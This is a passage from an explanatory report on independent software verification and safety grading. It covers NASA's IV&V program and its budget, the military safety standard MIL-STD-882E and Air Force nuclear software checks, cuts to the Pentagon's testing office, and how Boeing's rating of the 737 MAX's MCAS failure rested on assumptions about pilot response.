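NASA provides financial independence by paying for most IV&V from a central account, so a project manager who runs short of money can't cut the checkers' funding. NASA's leaders, the White House or Congress can still underfund the program. If the central money runs out and a project pays for its own IV&V, the checkers lose some of their protection from the project's budget problems.

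NASA sometimes lets the company building a system choose the organization that checks it. That organization works under contract to the company, and NASA may have trouble learning what it has found. To deal with this, NASA uses a "surveillance" team, which attends meetings between the company and its checkers, studies the checkers' plan and asks for their results. The team normally does no technical analysis of its own. If it suspects that the checkers' analysis is poor, it may examine the software itself, but it has to negotiate access with the company.

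Fixed-price contracts can also weaken oversight. NASA's safety panel examined the ones under which Boeing developed its Starliner capsule and SpaceX developed Dragon, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The panel concluded that using such contracts early, on spacecraft still in development, had made it harder for NASA to maintain enough technical oversight and had affected how the programs staffed their engineering and approached verification.

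### The missions that went without

For years, NASA did not know exactly which software needed IV&V. Auditors from the Inspector General's office found that the agency had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of software projects, as SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) reported. The facility therefore could not assess the projects it did not know about.

By 2014, the auditors thought NASA was identifying the right projects to check, but it could not afford to check all 17 it identified for that fiscal year. The president's budget would have covered only nine, and Congress added $7.8 million, which paid for four more. The four left out were three Earth-observing missions and a communications satellite, TDRS-L.

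The program could have used its money more efficiently. In fiscal 2013 it spent $37.5 million, of which $12.3 million went to running the facility and the program and $25.2 million to IV&V itself. Under the original grant, the university's research corporation should have paid to operate and maintain the Fairmont building, but NASA agreed to pay instead. Over 20 years NASA spent about $82.8 million on a building it did not own, including $993,000 to replace the roof. In 2013 the building housed about 47 of the program's staff and cost $3.41 million to maintain. That year the program also paid $556,128 to rent space next door for about 144 contractors.

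The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, or about $2.4 million a year, by moving its staff out. The yearly saving would be slightly more than the average cost of a project that Congress had added.

They also described TDRS-K, a mission that went without IV&V. The satellite relayed communications for spacecraft in low Earth orbit. In 2009 NASA identified its software as a candidate for IV&V but did not have the money. The project's managers arranged some extra checking on their own initiative. The people who did it were technically independent of the developer, but not managerially or financially independent.

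After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses which way the satellite is pointing, interfere with operations in orbit. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit until ground controllers sent up a software change. The IV&V program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro. The auditors added that the program might still have missed the fault.

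TDRS-K is therefore weak evidence that independence helps. The extra checkers may have missed the fault because they answered to the project, but they may also have had too little time or never looked at the gyro software. The case is stronger evidence of poor record keeping, since nobody entered the fault in the project's risk database, where engineers on later missions with similar gyros could have learned from it. NASA agreed to make projects assess and document the risk of going without IV&V.

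### Does the program find enough to justify its cost?

In fiscal 2022, NASA's program for independently checking software closed 26 high-priority risks that affected 15 projects, and 21 of those risks related directly to software assurance, according to NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*. One engineer, Fletcher Newell, identified more than 70 issues with clear mission impact in Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, and in the spacecraft SR-1 Freedom. The program named Newell its engineer of the year for 2025, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026).

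These figures show that the analysts find real problems in systems that competent engineers have already examined, but not how many of those problems the developers would have found later. The 26 risks include risks to the program's own work, so they are not a count of software defects.

An earlier version of NASA's *SWE-141* cites a review of four spaceflight projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of the agency's robotic spacecraft. The projects perceived concrete benefits from IV&V beyond those of their own checking. Project staff are well placed to judge whether a finding was useful, and they have little reason to flatter outsiders who criticize their work. But four projects at one laboratory are a small sample, and staff perceptions are weaker evidence than a comparison of projects with and without IV&V.

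The handbook makes a bolder argument by listing missions lost to software faults that IV&V could have caught, including Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 after a unit conversion error. But almost any fault looks easy to catch once investigators have explained it. The list also includes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was European, so its loss hardly shows a gap in NASA's program.

The return on investment from analysts' findings is hard to calculate. Suppose analysts find an error that costs $10,000 to correct in the requirements and would cost $1 million to correct in orbit. If nobody else would have noticed it before launch, the analysts have saved $990,000. If the developers would have caught it during testing and fixed it for $50,000, the saving is only $40,000. The estimate changes by a factor of about 25 depending on when someone else would have found the error, which a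 study has to guess.

NASA can't measure how well independent verification and validation (IV&V) works by comparing missions with and without it, because it gives IV&V to its most complex and expensive missions. Those missions might fail more often than simpler ones even if IV&V worked very well.

Some of the benefit of IV&V may not show up in a count of defects. Air Force representatives told Leveson's committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have escaped, and that having a capable team present pushed developers to do better work. If so, a program that improved developers' work might find fewer defects each year and look less useful. The representatives also warned that the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer useful information took to arrive.

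The program probably catches serious faults that projects would otherwise have missed, given how many problems its analysts find in software that developers have already reviewed. This evidence doesn't show how much of that comes from independence and how much from extra people with time to look, since a project could also find more defects by hiring 20 more internal testers.

### A proposed cut, then new staff

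In July 2025, Beard (2025), in *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*, reported that the White House wanted to reduce the program's budget from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. A follow-up by Beard, in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*, broke the figures down by account:

| NASA account | Fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Proposed for fiscal 2026 ($ million) |
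|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | 39.2 | 9.9 |
| Exploration | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Space Operations | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 43.3 | 13.8 |

The request would have cut the program's budget by 68 percent and NASA's overall budget by about 24 percent. NASA said it was consolidating its technical oversight and that the $9.9 million would support software assurance for future Moon and Mars programs. That would have left little for science missions, which were most of the projects the program checked in 2014. Unless NASA also changed its selection rule, science missions above the threshold would have had to pay for their own IV&V or seek waivers.

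Congress rejected the overall cut and kept NASA's funding near its 2025 level, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies*. The account that pays for most of the program received $3,000 million for fiscal 2026, down from $3,061 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That account also pays for much else, so its total does not show how much money reached Fairmont.

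Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator after the proposed cut. He had earlier listed the Fairmont facility among sites that offered opportunities for "deletion, consolidation" or at least standardization, in a leaked plan that AIP's FYI obtained. But as administrator, he wrote in a 2026 letter to staff, published by NASA, that no facility closures were being considered. He also ordered the agency to bring essential technical work into the civil service. Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversees the Fairmont staff, chose the facility as its first site for this change, according to a May memo reproduced in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026).

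NASA hired 51 civil servants at the facility and held a swearing-in ceremony on August 10. Newell, one of those sworn in, had already worked there as a contractor, so the hiring added fewer than 51 people to the workforce.

The analysts now check several vehicles NASA intends to use to return astronauts to the Moon, including the Orion capsule and the landing system. The projects they check have also lost staff. GAO found in 2026 that NASA's civil service workforce had shrunk by nearly 22 percent in 2025, and that 25 of 36 projects reported effects from the reduction. The White House has again asked to cut the agency's budget by more than 20 percent, this time for fiscal 2027.

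## How American defense sets rigor and keeps testers independent

The American military's main safety standard grades software by how bad a failure would be and how much the software can do before a person or another safeguard intervenes. Unlike NASA, which ranks flight software partly by how likely it is to contain hidden defects, the standard does not estimate likelihood. The grade determines how rigorous the checks must be, but other rules determine who does them. The strictest of those rules cover nuclear weapons, and the best known created a Pentagon office that oversees the testing of new weapons.

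### Why the standard leaves out the odds of a software failure

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which dates from 2012, covers the safety of military systems of every kind. For most hazards it uses a matrix much like the IEEE one, which turns severity (consequence) and probability into a high, serious, medium or low risk. Unlike IEEE, the department attaches figures to its severity categories:

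| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
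| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no days of work | Less than $100,000 |

Environmental damage counts too, and any one kind of harm is enough to put a hazard in a category. Losing a $12 million drone is therefore rated "catastrophic," as a death is, even if no one is hurt.

For software, engineers still rate the severity of a failure but not its probability. The standard says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Most software is specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. A pump manufacturer can run a thousand identical pumps until they break to estimate roughly how long the next one will last. Running a thousand copies of a guidance program wouldn't give a similar estimate because they all contain the same errors, and failure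 records from another missile's program would describe different code.

Some methods still need a failure probability for software. One is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts calculate the chance of the accident by combining the chances of those failures. According to Smith's slides on software in fault trees, analysts typically set the software's failure probability to 1, as if it always failed.

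Suppose that a program controls the pressure in a fuel tank, and that a separate relief valve fails to open once in every thousand times it is needed. With the software's probability set to 1, the chance that the tank bursts when the valve is needed is:

1 × 0.001 = 0.001

Without the valve, it would be 1. The analysts give the software no credit for being well written, so the result depends entirely on what else could prevent the accident. The military standard grades software in much the same way.

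### Control categories and the criticality index

Engineers put each software function into one of five control categories, according to how far it acts without a human or another safeguard:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no possibility of a planned intervention that would prevent an accident |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
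| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety information that operators use in decisions, but that they need not act on to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information |

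They then combine the category with the severity to get a software criticality index. An index of 1 is the most critical, whereas the most critical integrity level in IEEE 1012 is 4.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum "level of rigor", which is the department's term for the depth and breadth of the checks. It also sets the risk that the program must record if it leaves those checks undone:

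| Index | Minimum checks | Recorded risk if they are missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
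| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety | None |

At index 3, analysts study what the software must do and how its main parts fit together. At index 2, they also study the detailed design. Only index 1 requires them to analyze the code as well.

The index in the second table determines how much work engineers must do before anyone can conclude that a program is safe. Although the table resembles a risk matrix, the standard states that it "is not an assessment of risk", and a program with an index of 1 can be safe. Leaving out probability also avoids a weakness of the IEEE matrix, which can lower the grade of emergency equipment because emergencies are rare.

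A program manager who is short of money can decline to pay for the checks on index 1 software. The manager must then document that decision and prepare a formal assessment so that someone with the proper authority can accept a high risk. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the system's users, equal in rank to the official accepting it, must also agree in writing. These requirements are harder to ignore than the equivalent rule in IEEE 1012 because named officials must sign for the risk.

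### A targeting program as adviser and as gunner

Suppose a program on a patrol ship picks out small boats that look like attackers. A mistake could kill the crew of a fishing boat, so the severity is catastrophic no matter how the ship uses the program.

At first the program only advises the sailors on watch, by drawing a box around a suspicious boat on a screen. The sailors also have radar, binoculars and a radio, and if they decide to fire, they aim and fire the gun themselves. An engineer might call the program influential, which is category 4. Combined with catastrophic severity, that gives an index of 3, so analysts must examine the program's requirements and architecture and test it in depth, but they don't have to read its code.

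Now the navy connects the same program to the gun, because it expects attackers to arrive too fast for sailors to respond. The program selects a boat, aims and fires within two seconds. Nobody can intervene, so the program moves to category 1 and its index becomes 1. Analysts must now examine the design and the code. If they don't, the program office has to record a high risk instead of a medium one. The sea and the fishermen are the same as before, and the code that recognizes boats may be identical in both versions.

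In an intermediate version, the gun counts down for 30 seconds before firing, and an officer or a separate safety system can cancel the shot. This is roughly category 2, but for a catastrophic hazard the index is still 1, so adding a cancel button may make the gun safer without reducing the checks. To reach index 2, the designers would have to add independent backups for each hazardous condition and require someone to complete the command to fire.

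The adviser's grade is also debatable. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, which in the standard's glossary involves only marginal or negligible harm, while information that could lead sailors to kill a fishing crew is "safety-critical". That suggests category 3, which would put the program at index 2 and require an analysis of the design. But category 3 applies only when the sailors have several independent ways to catch a mistake. On a foggy night they might have only the screen, and the program would then need a stricter category than on a clear day.

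The categories also depend on how people behave after the system enters service. A crew that has seen the program draw the box correctly 500 times may stop checking with the binoculars. The program would then be choosing the targets in practice, even though its code and paperwork hadn't changed. People who supervise AI agents could stop checking in the same way.

The standard offers some protection against this. It ranks ways of reducing a hazard by their effectiveness and puts warning signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. Under the standard, designers should avoid relying on these alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical. Ordering sailors to double-check every box is a procedure, so the designers should look for something stronger, such as a second sensor that has to agree before the gun can fire.

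GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version of the standard, dated September 2023, as current. The Pentagon has been considering whether to keep the standard. Slides by DeLuca describe a working group that would recommend revising it, canceling it in favor of a non-government standard, or replacing parts of it with references to outside standards.

The software tasks include no requirement for independence. The "program" must perform them, so the contractor that wrote the code could also analyze it. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, decides whether to pay for the work.

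### Checking missile software in the 1960s and 1970s

Independent software checking grew out of the American missile programs of the 1960s and 1970s. *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) shows what could go wrong when a developer tested its own work. The Air Force doubted that existing software validation methods would be good enough for future systems, and paid Autonetics, a division of North American Rockwell, to examine how Autonetics itself had developed the software for the Minuteman III nuclear missile between 1967 and 1972.

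Brosius interviewed engineers and collected their files, relying heavily on their memories where there were no documents. The study listed about 40 significant changes, problems and additions, and traced 13 of them from the original requirement to the finished program. Some were examples of errors that verification had missed.

In the study, Brosius called Minuteman a highly successful weapon system but judged its software testing to be unstructured, undisciplined and "marginally adequate for even current needs". The testers had not properly identified their objectives or formalized their methods. They relied heavily on tests of the whole missile system, which Brosius thought later projects might not be able to afford.

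The study also described how Autonetics, the developer, relied on Minuteman for so much of its business that its staff thought in terms of supporting the whole program. This pushed them to keep to the overall schedule. Their attitude had advantages, since they wanted the missile to work, not merely to satisfy a contract. But a tester in that position would find it hard to ask for another three months.

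Autonetics' candor is a point in favor of self-assessment. But candor was easier because the customer had asked for criticism and the study covered software Autonetics had already developed. Reporting the same weaknesses in the week before a delivery would have been harder.

By the early 1990s, most critical defense projects used independent verification and validation (IV&V), according to the National Research Council. For the Navy's Trident submarines, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. The Council classed this as the classical, fully independent form of IV&V even though both laboratories belonged to the Navy, so an outside checker does not have to be a private company.

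### Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis

The Air Force is stricter about software that could help to detonate a nuclear weapon. Its manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) centers on "critical signals", which ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. They include the signals that authorize the weapon, arm it, launch the missile or release the bomb from an aircraft. The signal that makes the weapon safe is included because blocking it could be as dangerous as sending one of the others by mistake.

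The manual provides for three kinds of check:

| Check | Software it typically covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Software that can initiate, alter or validate a critical signal, or that shares memory with software that can affect one | An organization independent of the developer |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Software that passes on targeting data or critical signals without being able to alter them, some navigation software and some test equipment | An organization independent of the developer |
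| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updated software that is unlikely to affect nuclear functions | The developer, or an organization that the program office chooses |

Encryption can determine which check a component needs. Suppose a component converts an arming signal from one digital format to another. If the signal is encrypted and the component can't interpret it, the component can't meaningfully change it, and the technical evaluation may be enough. If the component can read and rewrite the signal, it needs the full cross-check.

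The Air Force draws the same distinction as the control categories, based on human involvement. Software that protects a weapon with a person's help generally gets the technical evaluation, while software that protects it entirely on its own gets the cross-check.

The first two checks require technical, managerial and financial independence. The program office, which manages the weapon's development, chooses the checkers, and the nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center must approve the choice. Several rules keep the two sides apart:

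- The developer and the checkers can't belong to the same company. If both are in government, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or an agency.
- The developer can't bring a former checker onto the project for three years, or for the length of the last software release cycle if that is longer. A contractor may still employ the person on other work.
- The checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and don't share their methods, plans or other verification data with the developer.
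- The checkers assemble their own tools, obtaining them from the original suppliers where possible. The two sides may share a laboratory but not use it at the same time.

The hiring rule removes a temptation that a budget rule would not, because a checker whose salary comes from elsewhere might still go easy on a company that could offer a better job next year.

The Air Force departs more sharply from civilian practice by keeping its cross-check team's findings from the developers. NASA's analysts share their findings with developers, but the Air Force team sends its report directly to the Safety Center. The team has to consider that someone on the development team may have planted a fault deliberately, and a saboteur who knew the tests could write code that passed them. The drawback is that honest developers learn less from the checks while they are still writing the software.

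For a cross-check, the team develops its own safety requirements and test procedures, including procedures designed to uncover sabotage. It must examine the source code, not just the documentation. When the developer modifies certified software, the team must analyze every component that connects with it. The team must also protect its own work from sabotage, and the manual requires secure records of the code, tools and procedures the team used. At the end, the team should compile the code itself and compare the result with the delivered software, bit for bit. Otherwise, it could approve one version while the Air Force installed another.

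The hardest part is proving that something cannot happen. In a research proposal published by Inknowvation, Analytic Design Laboratories proposed building tools for cross-checks and gave the example of a missile that must never launch without the proper codes. Testers can easily confirm that the missile launches when it receives the right code. Confirming that nothing else can launch it is much harder, and engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable. If the code had six digits, a team could try all 999,999 wrong ones and still not know what would happen if a garbled message arrived while the computer was restarting. This is why the checkers have to study the software's source code as well as test the software.

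In this scheme, rigor can increase without a matching increase in independence. Moving from regression testing to the technical evaluation brings in an outside organization. The cross-check then mostly adds depth, security and suspicion, because the organizational separation is already complete.

The checkers are well insulated from the software's developers but less so from the program office, which wants the weapon finished, because the program manager designates both the developer and the checkers. The Safety Center helps offset that office's influence, since it must approve the checkers and their plan and receives their report.

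### The Pentagon's testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to be independent of all the military services, whereas nuclear software checkers are independent of one developer. Congress created the director's office in 1983, and the president nominates the director, subject to Senate confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Lawmakers were concerned that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress lacked the information it needed to oversee them, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) recounts.

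Operational testing is closer to validation than to verification. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, explains that this testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. A radio could meet every specification for range and battery life and still be useless to soldiers who can't work its buttons with gloves on.

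The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. Before a major weapon can go into full production, the director must report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director can't veto production, but an official who approves a weapon after a bad report knows that Congress has read it.

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, is an example of how this can work. In November 2000, Philip Coyle, then the director, reported that the Marine Corps version was operationally effective but not operationally suitable, because it was too unreliable and needed too much maintenance. The Navy's own testers had judged it both effective and suitable. The Navy was due to decide on full production that December but did not go ahead. On December 11, an Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing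 four Marines. The Pentagon approved full production only in September 2005, after changes to the aircraft and new operational testing.

Because of the crash, we can't tell how much of that delay was due to Coyle's report, and the Pentagon kept buying Ospreys in the meantime, though at a lower rate. The delay is less informative than the fact that testers inside the service and an official outside it disagreed about whether the same aircraft was fit for use, and that the outsider's conclusion went to Congress.

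### The 2025 order

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). It had a staff of 94 at the time, 82 of them civilians (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). Officials had seven days to notify the civilians who were losing their jobs and to end the work of contractors who supported the office. All the office's senior executives went on leave immediately. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties.

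Hegseth justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found functions that were redundant, nonessential or not required by law, and that these made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The order put the savings at more than $300 million a year. His argument has some basis, since the services have their own testers and slow reviews hurt soldiers who are waiting for better weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior defense officials thought the cut could speed up the fielding of weapons but risked losing critical independent oversight.

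Other critics were harsher. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the decision would lead to service members' deaths and waste taxpayers' money. In October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous" and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). POGO pointed out that the contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise, so the office was losing staff and contractors at once. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the Pentagon was cutting the test office's budget by 80 percent.

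A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. Its count of authorized civilian posts, which differs slightly from the number of people in the press reports, shows a steep fall and a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
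| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also oversaw fewer weapons programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

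The smaller list did not make up for the lost staff. The four warfare divisions had 62 posts before the order, or about one for every four programs on the 2024 list. In January 2026 they had 28, or about one for every six programs on the shorter list. At the low point in June 2025, there would have been one for every ten.

The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A contractor managed the office's test data, so when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, it also disrupted the office's access to that data for about two months. Losing secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee.

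GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts. Such a case might take years to appear, because troops would first have to use the weapon in conditions that testers should have tried. A shortage of staff also makes it less likely that anyone would record the fault.

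### What the law protected

The law protected the office but not its staff and contractors. The secretary's order could not abolish the director's post or the report required before full production, and it instructed Quade to keep the office in compliance with the statute. Once the Pentagon had decided to keep only what the law required, any function that Congress had not written into law could be cut.

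The cut reduced the office's rigor more than its formal independence. The remaining officers still worked outside the military services and could still criticize a weapon, but they had less time to understand it and could miss problems as a result. Quade's appointment is a separate concern because it put a Navy official in charge of an office that oversees Navy weapons, without a new Senate confirmation. Quade may have been fair, but confirmation is one way Congress protects the office from the people it monitors.

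Congress had the chance to reject the proposed cut to NASA's budget, but at the Pentagon a two-page memo changed the staffing within days. A guaranteed budget held outside the department, or a minimum staff set by law, would have been harder to override. Either would also have made it harder to remove posts that really were redundant.

The law's protection only partly covers some weapons programs. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for developing and fielding weapons, and the office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Program managers have more reason to seek a different legal category when more of the checking depends on it. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider explicitly requiring the office to oversee both these programs and classified ones. It also questioned whether the director had enough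 authority over staffing to provide the oversight that Congress expected.

By mid-2026 the office had a new director, who was trying to restore some of the lost senior posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had given the deputy jobs, previously held by senior executives, to lower-ranking assessors, who kept their existing jobs and did not become supervisors. In June it was still analyzing whether its staff matched its workload. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law, but the office had not submitted it by May.

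## Software levels in civil aviation and the misrated flight control of the 737 MAX

In civil aviation, software is graded by how much harm its failure could do. That single grade determines both how many objectives the software has to meet and how many of them have to be checked by someone who didn't do the work. Both numbers rise with the potential harm.

The list comes from DO-178C, a standard that manufacturers use to satisfy regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Before anyone applies it, safety engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They work out what each function of the aircraft could do wrong and classify the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. That classification leads to one of five software levels:

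| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with deaths | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 5 |
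| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

The counts are from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. Some other tables give slightly lower numbers in the last column.

Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, but only three more that need independence. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, but 12 more need independence, so this step mostly gives existing work to a second person.

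DO-178C's independence requirement is weaker than NASA's or the Air Force's. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, independence means that whoever verifies an item did not produce it. A colleague with the same manager and the same deadline would qualify. This is a limited form of technical independence, with no managerial or financial independence.

### What the tests must cover

Rigor also rises with the level, for example in structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* explains that code no test reaches may be dead code that programmers should remove, or it may do something unintended.

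Level D has no structural coverage requirement. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program lowers an airplane's nose when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and a sensor reports that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. Four tests could cover that decision:

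| Test | Autopilot off? | Flaps up? | High sensor reading? | Lowers the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Test 1 is enough for Level C because it runs the command. Tests 1 and 2 are enough for Level B, and Level A needs all four.

The program could pass all four tests and still lower the nose at the wrong moment if the sensor was broken. The tests confirm that the code follows its requirements. Engineers have to decide earlier, in the hazard assessment and the design, whether a single sensor should be able to trigger the command.

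### How Boeing rated MCAS

The example is a simplified version of MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which Boeing added to the 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer with their trim switches and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

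On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. The same thing happened on March 10, 2019, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, took part in both foreign investigations and examined Boeing's safety analysis. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the category for failures that reduce control or give the crew more work. Boeing used this classification even for cases where MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could.

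Besides the software level, the rating set the safety requirements for the equipment and for the crew's procedures and training. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one broken sensor could cause the failure. MCAS shared a computer with other functions, so programmers may have written its code to a higher level than a major failure requires. More thorough code checks would probably not have prevented the crashes, though, because the software responded to the false readings as designed.

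Boeing rated one MCAS failure higher, as "hazardous", in a wider range of flight conditions that airliners rarely enter. A hazardous failure may happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing counted the chance of being in those conditions, one in a thousand, toward that target. The rest of the calculation follows:

0.0000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.0001

The system itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, criticized this step in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team said the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to meet this safety requirement.

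### A rating that depended on the pilots

Boeing rated MCAS "major" because it expected pilots to stop a malfunction quickly. It told the NTSB that it had assumed four things, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
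- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognize a malfunction and three to react. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use those four seconds as a design assumption for ordinary pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome that. But the first activations on the accident flights lasted nine and ten seconds. At the same rate, the stabilizer would have moved about 2.4 and 2.7 degrees, more than twice as far.

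JATR found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on response times. The three-second figure dated to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. JATR cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

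Boeing had contrary evidence from a simulator session in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The same failure could therefore be major or catastrophic, depending on how quickly the pilot responded.

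Boeing's simulator tests also made the pilots' task too easy. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. A false reading from that sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews had to deal with these warnings while working out why the nose kept dropping. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response.

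The Lion Air airplane had the same fault the day before it crashed, but the crew on that flight recovered. According to the House committee, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The recovery shows that pilots could stop MCAS, but the pilot who diagnosed the problem was not busy flying the airplane, and a safety assessment could not assume that a third pilot would be there.

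### The redesign in 2016

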